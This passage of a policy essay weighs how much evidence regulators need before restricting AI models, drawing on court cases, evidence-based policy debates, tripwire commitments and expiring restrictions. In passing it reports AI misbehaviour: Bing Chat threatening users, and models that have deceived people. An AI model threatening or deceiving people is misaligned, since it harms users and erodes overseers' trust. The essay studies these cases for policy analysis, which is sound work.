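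| California | Publish and follow its own framework | No. The state could seek a fine if the release broke the framework |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No, for the same reason |
| US executive order and accord | Nothing compulsory | No. Officials could only ask |
| US export controls | Obtain a licence if the Commerce Department requires one | Foreign access, yes, and in June 2026 that ended access for everyone |
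| California under SB 1047, had it passed | Not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Probably, if a court agreed that the risk was unreasonable |

A government can also ask a court for an emergency order, as Florida's attorney general has done against OpenAI. Federal courts usually require strong evidence for such an order. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a preliminary injunction requires showing that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 0.5% yearly chance of a $20 billion attack would probably fail that test, although it can be enough to justify a $50 million restriction. Judges designed the test for disputes in which one side wants relief before it has proved its case, so it is a poor model for a regulator whose job is to prevent rare disasters.

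### Why regulators should face a demanding bar

The benzene case shows how much a mistaken restriction can cost. The new limit would have required $266 million of investment and about $34 million a year in running costs. An industry witness estimated that it would prevent at most two deaths every six years, which puts the running costs alone at about $102 million for each death prevented. OSHA rejected the estimate but offered no figure of its own, so nobody could tell whether the money would have saved more lives elsewhere.

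Stevens also worried that if suspicion were enough to justify regulation, OSHA could impose enormous costs on almost any industry with little discernible benefit, because thousands of workplace substances are suspected of causing cancer. AI raises the same problem. Nearly every capable model could help somebody commit some crime, so a regulator that had to show only a possible misuse could restrict any model it chose.

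Officials might use that freedom to punish a company that criticised them, or large developers might persuade a regulator to adopt rules that only they can afford to meet. Both are harder when the regulator must find a significant risk and defend that finding in court. The June 2026 directive shows the need for such a duty. The bypass may have been dangerous, and Anthropic may have handled it badly, but a company's attitude is not evidence of what its model can do. Without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell how much the danger and the company's attitude each influenced the directive.

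Freedom of speech is another reason for caution, at least in the United States. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the Constitution protected the publication of encryption source code against a licensing rule. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the court reached a decision. Model weights may not get the same protection, since people can't read them as they read code. But a government that banned their publication would probably have to explain to a judge why a vague fear of misuse justified the ban.

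A demanding standard of evidence protects the public less well against the opposite kind of capture, in which companies persuade a regulator to do nothing. Courts mostly review the actions agencies take, so someone who is later hurt by a model that officials chose to ignore will find it much harder to challenge that choice.

### Why the evidence may be out of reach

The first argument against a demanding standard of evidence is that only the developer has the evidence an AI regulator would need. OSHA's research arm could count leukaemia cases among workers at two Ohio factories, and even then it misjudged how much benzene the workers had breathed. An AI regulator can't count cases of a misuse that hasn't happened, so it needs test results, records of blocked requests and access to the model without its safeguards. If the regulator must prove danger, a developer with bad test results benefits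 from withholding them.

Wright described a similar problem in *Ethyl*. Researchers could not find people who had breathed no lead to use as a comparison group, and they could not ethically expose volunteers to harmful amounts of it. He concluded that certainty might come only after the harm, so an agency that had to wait for it could not prevent the harm. Researchers who study biological misuse face much the same limits.

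Delay also leaves people exposed to harm. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with an estimate of the deaths it would prevent. Workers had remained under the old limit in the years since 1978. OSHA could have done the analysis sooner, so the Supreme Court was not the only cause of the delay, but a stricter standard of proof gives an agency more work before it can protect anyone. Leukaemia develops slowly and employers can reduce exposure to benzene at any time, whereas an AI model's weights cannot be recalled once they are published.

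Legislators can answer much of this objection without letting agencies act on guesses. The EU lets the Commission demand documents and test models to look for evidence it doesn't yet have. Congress could go further and copy the laws that make companies prove a substance safe, though that would bring back the errors that worried Stevens. As a compromise, the law could require the regulator to show reasonable grounds for suspicion, such as a dangerous result on an outside test, before the developer had to produce its own results. If the developer refused, the law could let the regulator assume those results were bad.

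Such a rule would work best with a court or an independent panel that could read confidential evidence. Some of the evidence has to stay confidential because a published description of how to get around a model's safeguards could help attackers. But a judge can examine it in private, as American judges do in some national security cases. The developer could then contest a finding even if the public wasn't allowed to read it. Anthropic apparently had little chance to do this in June 2026.

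## Whether milder measures need less evidence

If an AI regulator lacks the evidence to justify a restriction, lawmakers could start with inexpensive measures that produce evidence. Researchers have argued over this idea since 2024 under the name "evidence-based AI policy". Both sides want evidence, but they disagree about what governments should do while there is little of it.

### The case for a high bar

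In September 2024, days before Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a significant law may do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risk. Scientists' understanding of AI risks was still quite limited, so the group called for more research, more transparency from developers, and an early-warning system combining laboratory tests with monitoring of actual misuse.

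The premise about costly laws is right, but the statement bases the standard of evidence only on how committal the policy is, not on the size of the harm. A restriction that costs $1 billion a year and halves the harm breaks even at a 10% yearly probability of harm if the harm is $20 billion, but at 0.1% if it is $2 trillion. The statement also doesn't define "highly committal", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers only bans or also measures such as compulsory tests.

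### Why thin evidence can mislead

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the evidence available now is a biased sample of the risks.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. This was a system fault rather than misuse, but a company can also leave misuse unreported.

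Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly check whether a model makes openly hateful statements about a group, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is harder to detect and often remains after training. Similarly, testers can measure how accurately a model answers questions about viruses, but not how many people would use those answers to hurt someone.

Finally, an unprecedented harm leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it broke apart during launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that the earlier successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. Statistically, nine safe flights rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

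These biases make it unsafe to infer a lack of danger from a lack of evidence, but they don't show that the danger is large. Other biases can make the danger look larger than it is. A researcher who finds an alarming capability usually gets more attention than one who finds nothing, and a developer may gain publicity by calling its own model dangerous.

A more practical objection is that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent anyone from gathering it. If lawmakers won't require developers to report misuse until someone proves that misuse is common, and only the developers' reports could prove it, the requirement will never pass.

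Bommasani later made a similar point in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about a follow-up article that he and 19 other scholars published in *Science* that year. He said policy should speed up the production of evidence, and acknowledged that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. He suggested that companies disclose more about how they reduce risks, that governments encourage outside testing before release, and that the law protect outsiders who test models in good faith.

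### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues quote three calls for more evidence before the government acts, and invite readers to guess the source of each. The quotations are hard to tell apart, though one is from a doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress who opposed Senate Bill 1047.

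The exercise shows that one can't judge a call for more evidence by its wording. People who oppose regulation of a harmless product would use the same words and be right, so the argument could be right about AI even though tobacco companies once abused it. The examples of tobacco and fossil fuels also can't show how often such calls are mistaken, because people remember them for dangers that were real.

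The evidence against smoking also included recorded deaths, whereas there are no known deaths from AI-assisted biological weapons. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, so by 1965 the doubters were disputing deaths that researchers had already counted.

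Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 statement had company ties that the statement didn't list. A note added in October 2024 says that several authors had unlisted affiliations but doesn't name the companies. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

The comparison with tobacco works better as an argument for disclosure. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while telling the public that the science was uncertain. AI developers also hold most of the evidence about their products. The California report uses the tobacco case too, but says the comparison is not meant to suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

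### Evidence besides observed harm

Newsom requested the California report in the month of his veto, and Bommasani and several other signatories of the 2024 statement helped write it. The report, published in June 2025, counts observed harms as evidence, along with prediction from theory, comparison with historical cases, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system behave dangerously.

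The report's example of prediction is a nuclear weapon, which we know would cause extensive harm without having to watch it explode. We can predict the size of the explosion from physics, but not whether anyone will set it off. With AI misuse, the uncertainty is often about whether anyone will cause the harm.

The report's modelling example is stronger. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, long before most of the damage was visible. But they had a physical theory and measurements to check it against. A model of AI misuse needs estimates of how many attackers there are and what they would do, and there is much less data on both.

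One of its historical cases is the early internet. Computer scientists were already warning about weak security in 1976. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it disabled or disrupted an estimated 5% to 10% of them within a day. By then the weaknesses were part of the internet's basic design and hard to remove. The case supports early action, but like the tobacco case, it involves a warning that came true.

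Adversarial testing provides the most direct evidence about a particular model, since testers can see what the model does. This evidence can justify a filter on a capability that testers have found, while the other methods are more useful for deciding which capabilities to look for.

### Rules that inform and rules that restrict

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think the same lack of understanding is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

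They list 15 process measures that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI safety institute.

The two sides are closest to agreement on milder measures. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency and suggested a registry. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, ranks reporting requirements and whistleblower protections first among early measures. Bullock (2026) argues that they would increase security without significantly harming innovation.

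They still disagree about whom such rules should cover. Many laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computing. Bommasani and colleagues objected that no solid evidence supported the chosen amounts, and wanted more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues reply that a company wrongly covered by a registration rule only has to do some extra paperwork. Their reply is convincing for registration, but less so for more burdensome rules.

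Some rules that produce information also restrict people:

| Rule | What officials or the public learn | What it can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a model | Who is building advanced models | Nothing, unless the agency can refuse to register one |
| Publishing test results | What the model can do | Very little, but nobody can take back a detail that helps attackers |
| Monitoring all use | Who attempts misuse | Users' privacy, and the publication of weights, because a developer can't monitor copies on other people's machines |
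| Testing before release | Whether the model is dangerous | Every release, for as long as the test takes |

Suppose the law requires a four-week test before release, and each week of delay costs users $25 million in lost benefits. Although this is an information rule, it costs $100 million per release, whatever the test finds. If a developer releases four models a year, that is $400 million a year, eight times the cost of the $50 million restriction in earlier examples. A law could lower the cost by letting the test run alongside the developer's own final checks, or by allowing the release to go ahead if officials haven't objected within two weeks.

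A mild measure can need more evidence than a severe one if it prevents very little harm. Suppose a warning label costs $1 million a year and prevents one ten-thousandth of a $20 billion harm, or $2 million. It is worthwhile only if the yearly probability of the harm exceeds 50%. A $50 million restriction that halves the same harm is worthwhile if that probability exceeds 0.5%. The evidence a measure needs depends on its cost compared with the harm it prevents. Milder measures usually need less evidence because they usually cost much less, but somebody has to check that they work.

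### When to restrict a capability

Anderljung and Hazell apply a similar comparison to restrictions. They point out that society can intervene at several stages: before misuse, by limiting capabilities; while harm is spreading, by containing it; or afterwards, by punishing whoever is responsible. They generally prefer to act at the later stages, because people then know more about what the user is doing. They think restricting a capability is warranted when:

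- measures at the later stages would not be effective enough
- the potential harm is large, either in absolute terms or compared with the benefits of legitimate use
- the restriction can target misuse with little effect on legitimate use.

AI that designs toxins is a good candidate for restriction. Defending everyone against a chemical attack is very hard, the harm could be severe, and a developer can block the most toxic designs while approving access for researchers who need them. Phishing is a poorer candidate because a fraudulent email can look much like a marketing email, so a filter that stopped one would often stop the other.

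Anderljung and Hazell also suggest a way to quantify the tradeoff. They divide the harm from misuse by the value of legitimate use, then multiply the result by the percentage of misuse the restriction stops divided by the percentage of legitimate use it stops. Suppose a model causes $50 million of expected harm a year and provides $1 billion of benefits, a ratio of 0.05. A filter that stops 60% of the misuse and 1% of the legitimate use scores 0.05 × (60 / 1), or 3, so the harm it prevents is three times the value of the benefits it removes. A ban that stops 90% of the misuse and all legitimate use scores only 0.045.

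None of these conditions requires past misuse. But anyone who proposes a restriction needs evidence about the danger, the available defences and the effect on legitimate users. Developers can measure this effect before any misuse occurs, as Anthropic did with an early version of its filters.

### Agreeing in advance on what to do

People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. They can record this agreement as an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, then the developer will delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. The capability that triggers the safeguards is called a tripwire. AI developers' capability thresholds work in much the same way.

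Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a tripwire for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, would have a substantial chance (such as more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon by using the model's advice. The developer may then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

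In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar "blueprint" that would match policy responses to possible conditions, such as a model capability or a demonstrated harm. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, noted the resemblance and argued that such commitments are themselves evidence-based, because no restriction applies until tests show that it should.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, would reserve tripwires for safeguards that are costly or take long preparation, and would let quick, cheap measures start once a risk seems "even somewhat plausible". For tripwires, he looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Large-scale fraud may not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents and prevent most of the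 damage.

### An example with an expiry date

A commitment is easier to evaluate if it specifies how the restriction ends as well as how it begins. Here is a possible commitment for a model that might help novices build a virus:

| Part | What the developer and regulator agree |
|---|---|
| Trigger | In a laboratory trial with 310 novices per group, those with the model, without its safeguards, succeed at least twice as often as those with the tools of 2023 |
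| Measure | A filter on questions about building viruses, vetted access for biologists, and no publication of the weights |
| Review date | Twelve months after the measure starts, with a repeat trial due by then |
| Condition for lifting the measure | The 95% interval from a repeat trial excludes a doubling |
| If the first trial is unclear | The whole measure applies, but the filter and vetting end after twelve months unless a repeat trial meets the trigger. The weights stay private until a trial excludes a doubling |

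Suppose 19 of the 310 novices with the older tools succeed. If 41 succeed with the model, the result meets the trigger and the measure starts. If 20 succeed, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.57 to 1.93, which excludes a doubling, so there is no restriction. If 28 succeed, the interval runs from 0.84 to 2.58, which neither meets the trigger nor excludes a doubling, so the filter and vetting apply for a year.

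This commitment changes who bears the burden of proof for the filter and vetting. The model stays restricted for the first year after an unclear trial because nobody has shown that it is safe, but after that, users get unrestricted access unless someone has shown that it is dangerous. The weights remain under a rule-out standard throughout because publishing them can't be undone. Repeating the trial would cost about $7.7 million at the 2025 laboratory trial's cost per participant, much less than the $50 million cost of another year of restriction.

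The condition for lifting the measure has to describe something that could happen. A model rarely loses a capability, so a promise to lift the restriction "when the model is no longer dangerous" might keep it in place forever. The developer and regulator could instead agree to lift it if new evidence shows that the first trial overstated the danger, or if circumstances change, for example if every supplier of synthetic DNA begins screening its orders.

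### Temporary restrictions that persist

Officials may keep a temporary restriction long after the reasons for it have gone, because they are likely to be blamed more for an attack that follows its removal than for research it prevents. The US pause on some pathogen research, still in force in late November 2026, is an example. President Trump's order set a deadline for officials to write a replacement policy, but no end date for the pause. Officials missed the deadline, and researchers remained subject to the pause. If it had been set to expire automatically, officials would have had a strong reason to finish on time.

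Other restrictions have ended fairly quickly. The US biosecurity board reversed its advice on the bird flu papers after about three months. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 after nine months. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks. In each case, the people who imposed the restriction could end it without new legislation and could cite a change, such as a revised paper, a rival model or a better filter. Governments and companies can relax restrictions, but these examples don't show that they usually do.

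Pesticide regulation is a more routine model. The California report describes how US regulators re-evaluate pesticides as the science changes and can grant conditional registrations and emergency exemptions. An AI law could likewise make each restriction expire unless officials publish evidence for renewing it. But a justified restriction might then lapse because an agency was slow or short of money. A single extension of perhaps 60 days would reduce that risk without allowing endless delay.

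### Measures too weak for the danger

A rule that only produces information won't stop an attacker, and it may take the place of a stronger rule. The first US tobacco regulation, in 1966, required cigarette packets to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The California report says that companies lobbied for this line instead of a more forceful warning, and that weak federal rules overrode stronger efforts by the states. Legislators who pass a reporting law for AI might also feel they have dealt with the problem.

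Some opponents of new AI laws argue for waiting. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* compares a regulator to a company that can postpone an investment until it knows more, and says regulators can "hold their authority in reserve". But they can do this only if a legislature has already given them that authority. Transformer warns that legislators may be too late if they start only after a model has reached a tripwire and then take another 24 months. The Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality* says that a government also needs years to build the capacity to oversee advanced AI.

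Legislators could therefore pass the mild measure and the power to impose a stronger one together, in a law that requires tests immediately and lets the regulator restrict any model that meets a trigger. The power would impose little burden if no model met a trigger, and the regulator wouldn't need a new law in an emergency. Transformer argues that it is too early to write specific triggers into law, because researchers don't yet know enough about which capabilities to test for. Legislators could leave the details to the regulator, but would then have to limit its discretion, for instance by requiring it to publish each trigger before testing a model against it.

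A trigger is also useless if people ignore it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI models have already done things, such as deceiving people, that in 2020 would have seemed good reasons for a pause. Its examples concern misbehaviour by AI systems, not misuse, and its triggers are hypothetical, not promises that a company broke. Still, once a developer's own model has reached a trigger, the developer can easily decide that the trigger was badly chosen. A legal trigger that the developer can't change by itself would be harder to evade.

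### Triggers met only after release

A model may pass every test before release but reach the trigger months later, once someone finds a way to get more capability out of it. The Carnegie Endowment suggests a safety buffer, similar to the margin Goldstein and Sastry recommend for tests. In the example above, the trigger could be a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2. This would restrict more models unnecessarily, so a buffer makes most sense when the restriction imposes little burden.

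A developer that discovers misuse late can usually still manage it by adding a filter, provided it has kept the model's weights private. Once it has published the weights, a trigger for adding safeguards no longer works, because the developer cannot control the copies other people hold.

Developers could partly solve this by offering a model through their own service for six months before publishing its weights. During that time, outside researchers could retrain it under supervision and look for capabilities that the first tests missed. People who need to run the model on their own machines would have to wait, and the researchers could not test what someone might do with techniques invented three years later. The remaining risk may be small enough to accept for a model far below the trigger, but for one just below it, the developer would need stronger evidence to publish the weights than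 to offer the model through its service.
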